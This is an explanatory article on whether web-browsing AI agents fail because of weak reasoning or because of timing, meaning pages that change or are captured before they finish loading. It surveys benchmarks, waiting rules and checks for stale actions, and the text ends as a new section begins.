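# Do Web Agents Fail Because of Weak Reasoning or Because of Timing and Changing Pages?

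## How a web agent works and what counts as an interface failure

A web agent is an AI model and supporting software that together carry out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling. Typical tasks are filling in forms, updating customer records, shopping and online research. The model operates the browser only through a layer of software called the harness, which captures the page, sends the capture to the model, turns the model's answer into mouse and keyboard input, and keeps a history of earlier steps.

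Agents of this kind still fail at many tasks, and there are two competing explanations. One is that the model reasons poorly, so it misreads the page, forgets part of the task or picks the wrong button. The other is that the page changes during the several seconds the model takes to choose an action, so a sensible choice no longer fits the page when the agent carries it out. Both kinds of failure can produce the same log entry, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how agents and web pages work.

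### One turn of the observe-act loop

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the observe-act loop that every current computer-use agent follows, whether it operates a website or a whole desktop. The harness captures the screen, the model chooses one action from a short list (click, type, scroll, wait, done), and the harness carries out the action, pauses briefly and captures the screen again.

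Suppose an agent has to move a grocery delivery to Friday. It has already picked Friday on the form and only has to click Continue. One turn might run as follows.

| Clock | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 s | Capture | The harness asks the browser for an image of the page: the form, with Friday selected and Continue near the bottom. |
| 0.2–3.0 s | Model call | The model receives the image, the task and the history, reasons, and returns an instruction to click 640 pixels from the left edge and 520 from the top. |
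| 3.0–3.1 s | Dispatch | The harness sends a mouse click to that point. A script on the page picks it up and sends the new date to the shop's server. |
| 3.1–4.1 s | Wait | The harness pauses for one second so that the page can respond. |
| 4.1 s | Next capture | The harness takes a new image. It shows a confirmation or, if the server is slow, the old form. |

The division into stages is illustrative, but the total is realistic. Li and Shi put the interval between captures at three to five seconds, including the model call, the action and the pause.

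The agent cannot see the page between the two captures. During the three seconds from capture to click, called the observation-to-action gap, the page can change so that the agent's decision no longer fits it. During the one second from click to next capture, the page may not finish responding, and the model then evaluates the click from an unfinished page.

These times vary widely. Grok-4, among the slowest models that Li and Shi tested, needed about 80 to 180 seconds for a single call. Newer systems are faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports output speeds up to 30% higher than those of the previous version, and an optional fast mode that raises the speed by up to 2.5 times. The harness also affects speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports that the new model and an updated harness together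 completed tasks 1.9 times faster than the company's previous system on a benchmark of web tasks. However, faster text generation shortens only the model call, not the wait for a slow shop server.

### Two ways of seeing a page and two ways of acting on it

The harness can give the model a screenshot, a text description of the page, or both. The text comes from either the DOM, which is the browser's structured record of the page's elements, or the accessibility tree, which is a condensed version of the DOM that browsers prepare for screen readers.

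Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) illustrate the difference in *TACTILE* with the word "Send". A screenshot can show the word, but usually not whether it belongs to an enabled button or what should change after someone presses it. An entry in an accessibility tree can supply the element's role (button, text field), name, state (enabled, selected, expanded) and supported actions. But many applications expose trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading, and an agent may have to fall back on the image for controls that consist only of a picture or for anything a script draws on a canvas.

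Grounding means turning an intended operation, such as "press Continue", into something the browser can execute. This can also be done in two ways. The model can give the coordinates of a point on the screen for the harness to click, or it can pick a named element, such as "the button called Continue", for the harness to find and press.

Clicking at fixed coordinates and clicking a named element fail differently when the page changes. A click at fixed coordinates always lands on something, so if the button has moved 60 pixels down and an advertisement has taken its place, the agent clicks the advertisement and the harness receives no error. If the agent names the element instead, the harness looks up its position at the moment of the click and can still find the button after it moves. If a script has replaced the element with a new one, the lookup may fail, but the log will contain an error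 message. Structured text can still be out of date, because a copy of the DOM, like a screenshot, shows the page only as it was when the copy was made.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues on Mac desktop tasks shows how much the choice can matter. They gave Codex, OpenAI's agent, a tool layer that uses named elements where possible, falls back on recognised text and then on the image, and checks the screen after each action. Success within 100 steps rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. It rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where the programs exposed good accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% on the rest. The layer changes perception, clicking and checking all at once, so the gain can't be attributed to named elements alone. But the result does mean that some failures that look like poor judgement by the model disappear with better tools.

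### Why a page changes while the agent thinks

A web page is a running program. When a browser opens an address, it receives a file of markup, builds the DOM from it and draws a first version of the page, which is incomplete on many commercial sites. Scripts then request search results, prices or delivery slots from a server and insert them as they arrive, often in place of grey placeholder boxes. The browser signals when it has loaded the files that the original page references, and a harness can wait for that signal, but it doesn't cover requests that scripts make later.

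Many sites are single-page applications. The browser loads one page at the start, and scripts then redraw parts of it in response to clicks. A shopper who goes from the basket to the payment form sees what looks like a new page, but the browser has not loaded one, so the harness gets no loading signal to wait for. Redrawing can also replace a button with an identical-looking copy, leaving the harness with a reference to an element that no longer exists.

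Some changes only move what is already on the page. When a cookie notice, advertisement or large image loads late, for example, everything below it shifts down. Other changes are timed, such as a carousel rotating, a notification closing or a ticket site releasing seats when its countdown ends. Logins also expire, especially during long tasks. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75. Both are long enough for a login to expire on a banking site with a short session limit.

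Changes also differ in how much of an agent's decision they invalidate. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built five small test tasks that cover the range: a notification that disappears, a balloon that drifts, a login code that expires, a button that shifts, and a trading signal that reverses. For the balloon, code and button, the agent's plan remains right and only a position or value needs updating. The plan becomes wrong when the trading signal reverses, and the agent has nothing left to click once the notification disappears.

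### One dead click, four explanations

In the grocery order example, the log might show a click at the coordinates of the Continue button, followed by an unchanged screenshot. The agent would look confused to anyone reading that log, especially if it then clicked the same spot three more times.

The Continue button may be greyed out because a phone-number field, marked with a red border, is empty. If the model overlooked that field, the failure is a misreading.

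The model may also understand the page but aim badly, so that the click falls just below the button. Errors can also arise when coordinates are converted between the model and the browser. High-resolution displays have more physical pixels than the screen's coordinate system has units, and Liu and colleagues note that agents commonly mix up the two.

A third possibility is that the page was not ready. Browsers often draw a button before the script that responds to it is ready, and a click in that interval does nothing. The same log appears when the click worked but the server took two seconds to respond and the harness captured the page after one. This is a premature observation. The old form is still on the screen, so the model can reasonably infer that its click failed.

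Finally, the page may have changed after the agent captured it but before it clicked. For example, a banner about holiday opening hours may have appeared at the top and pushed the Continue button down, so the click hit empty background. The action was valid for the page the agent saw but was out of date when the click happened.

Liu and colleagues give a similar list of possible causes for any failed step: an outdated observation, an ambiguous target, faulty coordinate conversion, keyboard focus in the wrong place, an unresponsive application, or a weak check of the result. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, more training might fix the overlooked phone number, and a longer wait would have fixed the click that came back too early.

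### The counterfactual test

A failure counts as an interface failure if the same model would have succeeded had the page waited for it, worked properly and been visible to it. If the model would still have failed under those conditions, the failure is a capability limit.

Each of the three conditions rules out a different problem. A page waits if it does not change during the model call. A page works if it loads completely, responds to clicks and does not block the agent. A page is visible if the captures contain what the task requires, including anything that appeared only briefly. Freezing a page during the model call does not help the agent see a notification that appeared and disappeared before the capture.

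Chen and Wang test the first condition experimentally. They give the same model the same task in paused runs, where everything relevant to the task stays fixed while the agent computes and acts, and in live runs, where it keeps changing. A model that succeeds in paused runs but fails in live ones can evidently work out what to do.

Success has to be measured as a rate over many attempts, because a model given the same page twice may answer differently. If an agent fails one run and then succeeds in one run with the page held still, the difference could be luck. Chen and Wang ran 100 trials for each data point in their main comparisons.

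The test also understates how often interface problems are enough to make a run fail, because it counts every run with two sufficient causes as a capability limit. Suppose the model overlooked the phone number and a banner also moved the button. Either problem alone would have made the run fail, but the test classifies it as a capability limit because holding the page still would not have changed the outcome.

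The model can still be partly at fault in an interface failure. Its list of actions includes "wait", and a more careful model might have used it, or looked at the page again before repeating a click. The failure still counts as an interface failure if a better-behaved page would have been enough for the agent to succeed. Similarly, a capability limit isn't always a failure of reasoning. The model's plan can be faultless and the agent can still click beside a motionless button, which counts as a capability limit. Read literally, the definition also covers cases where the harness miscalculates the coordinates. Some of the gains that Liu and colleagues obtained from better tools probably came from fixing failures of this sort.

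### The main benchmarks and current scores

Many of the figures in this field come from four benchmarks. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, involving spreadsheets, settings and files as well as the browser. It is a 2025 rebuild of an older test and, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, each of which could have made a capable agent fail. OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* describes an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, with one score for passing all of them and a partial score for the fraction passed. It also warns against comparing the results with those of OSWorld-Verified. WebArena, from 2023, has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and similar services. Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

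The table below draws on OpenAI's launch page and on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. The data for models released in November 2026 come from two news reports, Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | System | Score | Date (2026) | Source |
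|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | August | Yutori |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks, partial score) | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | September | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks, partial score) | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | September | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 64.5% | November | Rojas |
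| AutomationBench | Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% | November | Franzen |
| AutomationBench | Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% | November | Franzen |

Agents' Last Exam tests multi-step professional work. Its figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the 59.3% that OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra plus the 5.2-point gain in Rojas's report. AutomationBench tests business workflows, not browser use, so it is only a rough guide to skill on websites. It does show how fast models are improving, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% in OpenAI's September table, 20 points below its successor.

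Agents are improving so quickly that older scores soon go out of date. The best agent in the original WebArena study completed about 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people. Li and Shi describe scores on OSWorld rising from under 10% to above 50%. R&D World (2026) collected figures from the labs' own documents, which by June 2026 had reached 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, both above the human score of 72.4%.

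Most of this progress came on benchmarks where the screen changes little unless the agent acts. Li and Shi observe that existing benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, consist almost entirely of tasks an agent can solve from static screenshots, and Chen and Wang write that researchers typically test agents "as if the interface waits for them". OSWorld's machines keep running while the model generates its next action, but little that matters to the task changes in that time. WebArena's local copies of websites are similarly stable and lack the advertisements, consent banners and bot checks of the public web. Online-Mind2Web's live sites can have all three, so a low score there may reflect the websites as well as the model.

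## Taking the screenshot before the page is ready

Even a page that changes only when the agent acts needs time to respond, so the harness has to wait after each action before capturing the page again. A longer wait makes it less likely that the screenshot is taken before the page is ready, but it can leave the agent idle.

### How an early screenshot leads to a wrong action

Suppose an agent presses "Place order" and the shop's server needs six seconds to process the payment. The harness waits one second and takes a screenshot, which shows the same checkout page with the same button. The model has no sign that its click worked, so it decides to click again. The second click arrives about three seconds later, while the server is still working on the first order. Many shops disable the button after the first click or discard duplicate orders, but a shop that does neither will charge the customer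 twice.

Repeated clicks cause a different problem on controls that switch between two states. One click on a menu button opens the menu and the next closes it, so an agent that clicks whenever it can't see the menu may open and close it indefinitely.

False reports of missing content are harder to notice. If the harness captures a search page before its results arrive, the model may report that the shop doesn't stock the product and end the task. The saved screenshot also shows no results, so the answer looks correct to a reviewer.

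*An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of this kind from InfluxDB, a database with a web interface. An automated test created a label and then looked for it in the list of labels. The server had not finished storing the label, so it returned an empty list and the test failed. An agent in the same position could conclude that the label did not exist and create it again.

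People watch the page continuously, so they seldom make these mistakes. Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a browser-agent company, notes in *Building Browser Agents* that people follow loading indicators and adjust their timing to the speed of the page.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that 9.6% of steps started from a premature screenshot when agents ran 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks with the benchmark's standard harness. They counted a screenshot as premature if the screen changed noticeably in the half second before it and again before the next action. This measure is approximate because it can count a moving advertisement as unfinished loading and miss a page that pauses halfway. A premature screenshot also doesn't necessarily cause the agent to fail, since an agent that recognises a half-loaded page can wait and look again.

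### What a fixed wait costs

Pausing for a fixed time after every action is the simplest way to let a page settle, but no single length suits all actions. In the runs by Su and colleagues, the median time for the screen to settle was 1.22 seconds and the mean was 2.14 seconds, but the 99th percentile was 15.8 seconds. A one-second pause would have been too short for at least half of the actions. A 16-second pause would have been long enough for 99% of them, but on average the agent would have waited about 14 seconds longer than it needed to.

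Su and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula. Let T be the time the page needs to settle, t the fixed wait, and c the cost of a step spent on a premature observation. The expected waste per step is then

E[max(t − T, 0)] + c · P(T > t).

A longer wait before each screenshot adds idle time but reduces the time lost to looking too early. Suppose half of all actions settle in one second and half in five, and each premature screenshot wastes eight seconds. A one-second wait then wastes an average of four seconds per step, and a five-second wait wastes two. If only one action in ten is slow, the shorter wait is better, because it wastes 0.8 seconds per step and the longer one wastes 3.6. If every action took equally long, a fixed wait of that length would waste nothing. These figures count only time, but a premature screenshot can also lead to more serious errors, such as a duplicate payment.

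Su and colleagues report that the pause after each action ranges from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts. Two agents on the same leaderboard may therefore differ in how often they capture unfinished screens as well as in the quality of their models. The pauses also distort speed comparisons, because waiting 10 seconds after each action adds more than eight minutes to a 50-step task. The effect on success rates is probably smaller, since most OSWorld programs respond quickly and a learned readiness check that removed most premature observations left success rates about the same. A fair comparison of two models would still need the same waiting rule for both, or at least a report of each agent's rule.

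### What software testers found

Software testers had this problem long before web agents existed. An automated interface test is a script that clicks through a program and checks the result, and it can fail if it clicks or checks too soon. Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) examined 201 changes that developers of Apache open-source projects had made to try to fix flaky tests. They could classify the cause in 161 cases. In 74 of these (46%), the test had started a background operation and not waited properly for its result. Romano and colleagues found a similar share, about 45%, among 235 flaky interface tests. The share was higher in web projects (52.0%) than in mobile ones (32.5%). Of the 79 web cases, 47 involved an element that the browser had not finished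 drawing, 17 involved an animation, and 15 involved data that had not arrived.

In *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found an even higher share in six Microsoft projects, 78% of the fixes they could categorise.

These figures show that bad timing is enough to break a correct plan. A test script follows steps that a person wrote in advance, so its failures can't come from a model's poor reasoning. The figures don't measure what share of agent failures comes from timing, because the researchers looked only at tests that developers already knew to be flaky.

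Luo and colleagues found that in 20 of the 74 cases, developers had added or lengthened a fixed pause, which made failures less likely but never ruled them out. In another 42 cases, developers made the test wait for a specific condition, and 23 of those changes removed the flakiness completely. For example, a test in the HBase database project had paused two seconds for a server to respond. Its developers replaced the pause with a call that returned as soon as the server responded, and set a limit of three minutes for the whole test.

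A test that waits for a condition can have a long time limit because it moves on as soon as the condition holds. These limits averaged 13.04 seconds, while fixed pauses averaged 1.52 seconds.

Lam and colleagues warn against blaming timing too quickly. In 31% of the timing fixes they studied, developers had only increased a wait or a time limit. The researchers ran five of the affected tests 100 times each at several shorter settings. Four never failed, even at settings far below the developers' new value, so the increase had probably not fixed anything. The fifth failed in 73% of runs when the wait was short enough. Likewise, when an agent succeeds after someone lengthens its pause, the longer pause may not be the reason.

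### Rules for deciding that a page is ready

A harness that waits for a condition needs one it can check on any website. The table lists the common choices, each with an example of a page that meets the condition too early and one that is ready before the condition is met.

| Rule | The page counts as ready when | Too early on | Too late, or never, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sleep | a set time has passed | a payment that takes longer than the pause | a menu that opens at once |
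| Load event | the browser has loaded the files that the original page references | a single-page shop that fetches results after a click | a page with one stuck advertising image |
| Network silence | no request has been open for a set time, often 500 ms | a search box that sends its request 600 ms after the last keystroke | a chat page that always keeps a request open |
| DOM silence | no script has changed the page's elements for a set time | a page that shows grey placeholders while the server works | a live price ticker |
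| Pixel stillness | successive images of the page match | a page that pauses in mid-load on the word "Loading" | a rotating carousel |
| Named element | a particular element is present and usable | a results box that appears before its results | a form that returns an error message instead of the expected confirmation |

The load event doesn't show that a page is ready, because scripts can request more content after it fires. The *Navigations* page in the documentation for Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation library, states that in general "there is no way to tell that the page is loaded".

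On a single-page application, waiting for the load event doesn't delay the screenshot. According to Playwright's page reference, a wait for a loading state ends immediately if the current document has already reached that state. If an agent clicks "Next" in a single-page shop and then waits for the load event, it gets its screenshot immediately, because the event fired when the shop first opened.

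The load event can also come much too late. In a blog post by the monitoring company Checkly, *Why "page.goto()" is slowing down your Playwright tests*, the browser had built the DOM of a demonstration page after 159 milliseconds, but the load event came after 10.1 seconds and network silence after 12.6. One demonstration page can't show what is typical of websites, but it shows how much the wait can differ between rules.

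Playwright advises against treating a page as ready when its network activity stops, and recommends checking for the expected content instead. Grafana, whose k6 tool also automates browsers, explains in its documentation that network activity may never stop on "chatty" websites.

DOM silence and pixel stillness are measured on the page itself, so they can catch changes that involve no network traffic, such as a panel sliding open. However, both work only if the page keeps changing until it is ready and then stays still. Su and colleagues point out that neither is safe to assume, because a clock or cursor can keep moving on a finished page, and an unfinished page can pause while it loads. A harness can ignore very small changes, such as a blinking cursor, but it can still mistake a pause for a finished page.

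Waiting for a named element is the most precise method. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists what the library checks before it clicks. The description of the element must match exactly one element on the page, and that element must be visible, enabled, uncovered, and the same size and in the same position for two consecutive animation frames. If these checks do not pass within the time limit, the click fails with an error. For example, a site might disable its "Sign Up" button while it checks whether a user name is free, then replace it with a new, enabled button. Playwright waits for the new button and clicks it.

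These checks help web agents less than they help testers. If a harness clicks at coordinates, Playwright has no element to check. The checks also happen before the click, so they do not guarantee that the next screenshot shows the finished result. Waiting for a specific result requires knowing what will appear. A tester knows this because the expected result is part of the test, but an agent that has just submitted a form could get a confirmation, an error message or a request for a security code.

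Even a button that passes every check may do nothing if the page has not yet attached its scripts, a step called hydration. Text typed too early may also disappear. Playwright's documentation recommends keeping the controls disabled until the scripts are ready, which only the site's developers can do.

### How WEBSERV waits

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBSERV*, built a rule based on network silence into an environment for training and testing web agents. It works in four steps:

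1. The harness checks that the target element is still usable, scrolls it into view and performs the action.
2. Code inserted into the page intercepts `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`, the two browser functions with which scripts usually request data, and keeps count of the requests in progress.
3. The harness captures the page once no request has been outstanding for a set period, for example 500 milliseconds.
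4. If no such period occurs within the time limit, the harness returns an explicit error.

The half second of silence matters because one request often triggers another. Suppose the agent clicks Continue on the grocery form at 0 seconds. The first request saves the new date and ends at 2.4 seconds. A script then requests the updated order, which arrives at 3.1 seconds, and the harness captures the page at 3.6 seconds. A one-second pause would have captured the old form, and a rule without the half second of silence could have captured the page between the two requests.

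Because WEBSERV counts requests after every action, it also works on single-page applications, where the load event is useless. If the page doesn't become quiet, the explicit error lets the model choose to wait, and anyone reading the log can see what happened. A harness that uses a fixed pause passes the unfinished page to the model as if it were finished.

Lu and colleagues overstate the rule when they write that it guarantees fully rendered content. Counting these requests does not account for images or for data that a server pushes through an open connection. It also would not have helped in the InfluxDB case, where the request finished normally but returned an empty list because the server was still storing the label.

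The same models scored higher in WEBSERV than in the original WebArena in most of Lu and colleagues' comparisons. On code-hosting tasks, GPT-4o rose from 10.0% to 43.3% and the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 10.0% to 16.7%, while OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, stayed at 46.7%. On shopping tasks, o3 rose from 33.3% to 37.8%.

But besides waiting better, WEBSERV shortens the page description and marks which elements a user can click. When Lu and colleagues removed only the visual cues for clickable elements, GPT-4o's score on the code-hosting tasks fell from 43.3% to 23.3%. Much of its gain therefore came from a better description of the page, and the comparison does not show how much came from the waiting rule.

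### Waits that last minutes

Some tasks require waiting for an event after the page has loaded. A ticket page can be complete and responsive an hour before the tickets go on sale. The rules above don't help with this wait, because the page is ready.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a job board. In one task, the agent must watch a stock and report when it reaches $520. In another, it must apply for a job as soon as a new listing mentions a particular skill. Each task runs for ten minutes by default, and the event happens at a random point in that time, except in 20 tasks where it never happens. An agent fails those 20 if it reports success.

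The researchers gave agents one of two waiting tools. With `sleep(time)`, the agent chooses how long to pause, then looks at the page and pauses again if nothing has happened. With `wait_for(condition, timeout)`, the agent describes what it is waiting for, and the harness watches the page and resumes the agent when the content changes to match that description.

The difference was large on tasks stretched to 40 minutes. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 56% of them with `sleep` and 69% with `wait_for`. The `sleep` version also cost about ten times as much, $4.65 compared with $0.48, because each check of the page requires another model call.

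Repeated checking can also make a timing problem look like a memory problem. Some tasks ask for a relative change, such as 100 more likes on a post, so the agent has to remember the starting number. Maldaner and colleagues note that an agent with a long history of checks might easily forget it. Long pauses are risky too, because the benchmark stops a run 30 seconds after its scheduled end, and an agent that is paused when a late event occurs may resume too late to respond.

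## Clicking on a page that has changed since the screenshot

Even if the harness waits for the page to finish loading before taking the screenshot, the page can change while the model is choosing an action. The agent then carries out an action based on the earlier version, which researchers call a stale action. How often this happens depends on how long the model takes and how quickly the relevant parts of the page change.

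### How long the gap lasts

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the observation-to-action gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. This gap is the time between the harness capturing the screenshot and sending the click or keystroke. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Because the gap varied so much across only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, from about 4 to 9 seconds. On a simple checkout form, the gap was shorter and varied less, averaging 4.06 seconds over 45 runs.

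*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between screenshot and action for five Android agents on three tasks, with ten trials per task. The average gap for each agent and task ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, though individual gaps may have been shorter or longer. The gap depended more on the agent than on the task. mobiagent averaged between 5.50 and 5.58 seconds on all three tasks, while Mobile-Agent-v3 averaged at least 10.96 seconds on each.

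Task times in a speed benchmark suggest a similar figure. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 268 seconds and 32.5 steps per OSWorld task at its medium reasoning setting, or about eight seconds per step. Standard harnesses take two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot, which leaves five or six seconds between that screenshot and the next action. Steps were no shorter at the low reasoning setting, taking almost nine seconds each.

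### What makes an action stale

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal definition. Let s_c be the state of the page when the harness captures it and s_u its state when the action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action is stale if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In the grocery example, the action a is a click 640 pixels from the left and 520 from the top. In the state the agent saw, that point is on the Continue button. If a banner loads late and pushes the button down, the same point is on empty background, and the action is stale. If the agent had instead asked for "the button called Continue", the action would refer to the same button in both states and would not be stale. The second condition implies the first, but stating both shows that a page can change without affecting the action.

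Su and colleagues define staleness by validity instead. They set v(a, s) to 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 otherwise. An action is stale if v is 1 on the screen the agent saw but 0 on the screen the action reaches. This definition handles expired login codes more naturally, because typing the same six digits into the same field can be valid at one moment and invalid the next. It also excludes actions that were wrong from the start. If the model picked the wrong button and the layout then shifted, v was 0 throughout, so the error still counts as the model's.

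Chen and Wang use "stale" more narrowly, for an action chosen when newer evidence was available before the controller fixed its decision. They call an action "invalidated" if the page changed between the decision and the action's arrival. Using the newer evidence can correct a stale action, but revising the decision comes too late for an invalidated one. In an ordinary harness, the model call takes up most of the time between the screenshot and the action, so most changes happen early enough for a last-moment check to catch them.

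### Layout, data and validity

Jiang and colleagues sort the page changes that cause trouble into three kinds.

The first is a change of layout. In one of their examples, a shop displays an item the user wants, then an advertisement loads in its place and pushes it down. A click at the item's old position opens the advertisement. They also found a similar overlap on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loaded late and covered part of the area a reader would click to continue.

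Data can change while the layout stays the same. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The screenshot shows $500, so the model decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the click arrives. The click lands where the model intended and buys a ticket that is over the user's limit. Anyone who sees only the instruction and the receipt would conclude that the agent ignored the limit.

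An action can also become invalid because time has run out, as with a one-time login code. Suppose the agent acts six seconds after each screenshot and the harness takes another 2.5 seconds to capture the next page. An agent that reads the code at 0 seconds types it at 6, receives a new screenshot at 8.5 and presses "Log in" at 14.5. If the code changes every 30 seconds and the agent reads it at a random moment, the code will expire before submission in about half of all attempts. If each code lasted only ten seconds, every attempt would fail.

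Letting the model type the code and press Enter in a single step would cut the delay to six seconds. Vardanyan batches actions this way to fill in forms, which reduced the number of calls from 38 to 10 on a form with 28 fields. Batching is riskier on changing pages, however, because the model's view of the page is older when the last action runs than when the first one does.

### Ten agents on changing pages

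Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to test how agents cope with these changes. It has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule and five tasks on real websites. The website tasks involve rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google spreadsheet. The researchers tested ten open-source agents, some made for browsers and others for whole desktops. All ten failed on at least two of the three kinds of change.

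| Kind of change | Built cases | Real sites | Seven agents | Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | 2 | failed all 5 | withstood all 5 |
| Data | 4 | 3 | failed all 7 | failed all 7 |
| Validity | 2 | 0 | failed both | failed both |

The three agents that withstood the layout changes act on named elements, while the other seven click at coordinates. Reading the page as structured text was not enough. The agent Midscene reads structured text but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every layout case. This is only one agent, but its failures fit the formal definition of staleness, which depends on what the action refers to and not on how the model read the page.

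The tasks are short and their instructions are simple, so weak planning is unlikely to explain such uniform failures. Jiang and colleagues also added a warning about page updates to the prompt of one agent, OpenAI's sample application for computer use, and it still failed in all 14 cases. They counted a case as a failure if any of its ten runs went wrong, so the warning may have made failures rarer without changing the result. Even so, a warning is unlikely to help much, because the model can't see the page between the screenshot and the click, and taking another screenshot only creates another gap.

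Some of the data cases are very strict. On Yahoo Finance, the agent had to report Apple's share price, and it failed if the page showed a newer price by the time it answered. The price updates every few seconds during market hours, so an agent with a six-second gap would nearly always fail, although many users would accept a price that was six seconds old. In the plane-ticket case, the purchase page does not show the new price. A shop that displayed the total again before payment would give the agent a chance to notice the increase.

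### Why naming an element helps only with layout

An agent that names an element can still click a button that has moved, because the harness looks up its position just before the click. The lookup doesn't help with the plane ticket, because it finds the "Buy" button even if the price has changed. The model checked whether the price was at most $600 while it was reasoning, then sent the harness an instruction to press "Buy" that didn't include the price limit. Similarly, the harness can find the right field for the login code but still types the digits the model read several seconds earlier.

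Even the protection against layout changes depends on how the harness labels elements. Many harnesses number the elements in each snapshot, and the model refers to them by these numbers. Vardanyan notes that number 10 might be a "Cancel" button in one snapshot and a "Delete" button in the next. His harness therefore adds the snapshot number to each reference, so that "1:10" means element 10 in snapshot 1, and an action that refers to an outdated snapshot fails safely.

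A version number shows only whether the harness has taken a new snapshot since the model made its choice. In *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several devices, a check of this kind blocked actions based on outdated snapshots. But when the page changed and no new snapshot followed, the agent applied the wrong option in both attempts. An ordinary harness takes no snapshots during the model call, so version numbers alone do not protect against page changes in the observation-to-action gap.

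### How often actions go stale

DynWeb shows what happens when a page changes between the screenshot and the action, but its pages were built to change at chosen moments, so it can't show how often this happens in normal use. In Su and colleagues' runs on 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks, the screen changed during this gap in 17.4% of steps. They counted changes as small as 0.04% of the screen, or about 29 by 29 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 display. The area around the target changed in 1.2% of the actions that had a target.

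The rate was much higher on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, Li and Shi's collection of tasks on changing pages such as live dashboards, carousels and games. When Su and colleagues switched off their system's check before each action, the target area had changed since the screenshot for 15.9% of targeted actions. An ordinary harness might do worse, because other parts of their system still restarted the model when a new dialog or error appeared.

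These figures are estimates that can include harmless changes near the target, such as a button changing colour, and miss important changes elsewhere on the page, such as a price rise. But measurement error is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference. Stale actions are a minor problem on ordinary desktop tasks but a frequent one on pages that keep changing.

### Checking the page just before the click

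Jiang and colleagues reduce the gap by having the browser record changes while the model thinks. Their check has four steps:

1. When the harness captures the page, it starts two monitoring functions built into browsers. `MutationObserver` records changes to the DOM, and `ResizeObserver` records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The browser logs changes during the model call. A filter keeps those that could affect an action, such as new elements, altered text or a disabled button, and ignores purely cosmetic ones such as a new background colour.
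3. Just before the action, the harness reads the log.
4. If the log is empty, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise it cancels the action and alerts the user.

OpenAI's sample application failed all 14 DynWeb cases without the check. With the check added, it performed no stale actions in ten runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per turn.

Reading the log and clicking are separate commands, so the page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between them. If a change is equally likely at any point in a gap of 6.51 seconds, about 2% of changes will fall in those last 0.13 seconds. Jiang and colleagues tested this directly by making the page change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds after the capture, roughly when the agent was finishing its reasoning. The check missed the change in 3 of 1,000 trials.

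Closing the remaining gap would require help from the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit an action with a condition, such as the target's identity and position, and the browser would act only if the condition still held. For the plane ticket, the condition could include the price. Browsers don't currently offer this.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other parts of a page that refresh themselves can trigger the check, but they do not measure how often. Their test counted only stale actions, so a check that cancelled everything would also have scored perfectly. They also don't report how many tasks the agent completed after a cancellation. On a page with a live price ticker that updates every two seconds, the log would almost always contain a change after a six-second model call, and the agent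 might never get to click. A login page with a visible countdown would cause the same problem even while the code was still valid.

The check also misses changes that the page doesn't show. If a shop sells its last item but does not update the page, the log stays empty and the agent tries to buy an item that is out of stock.

### Comparing screenshots instead
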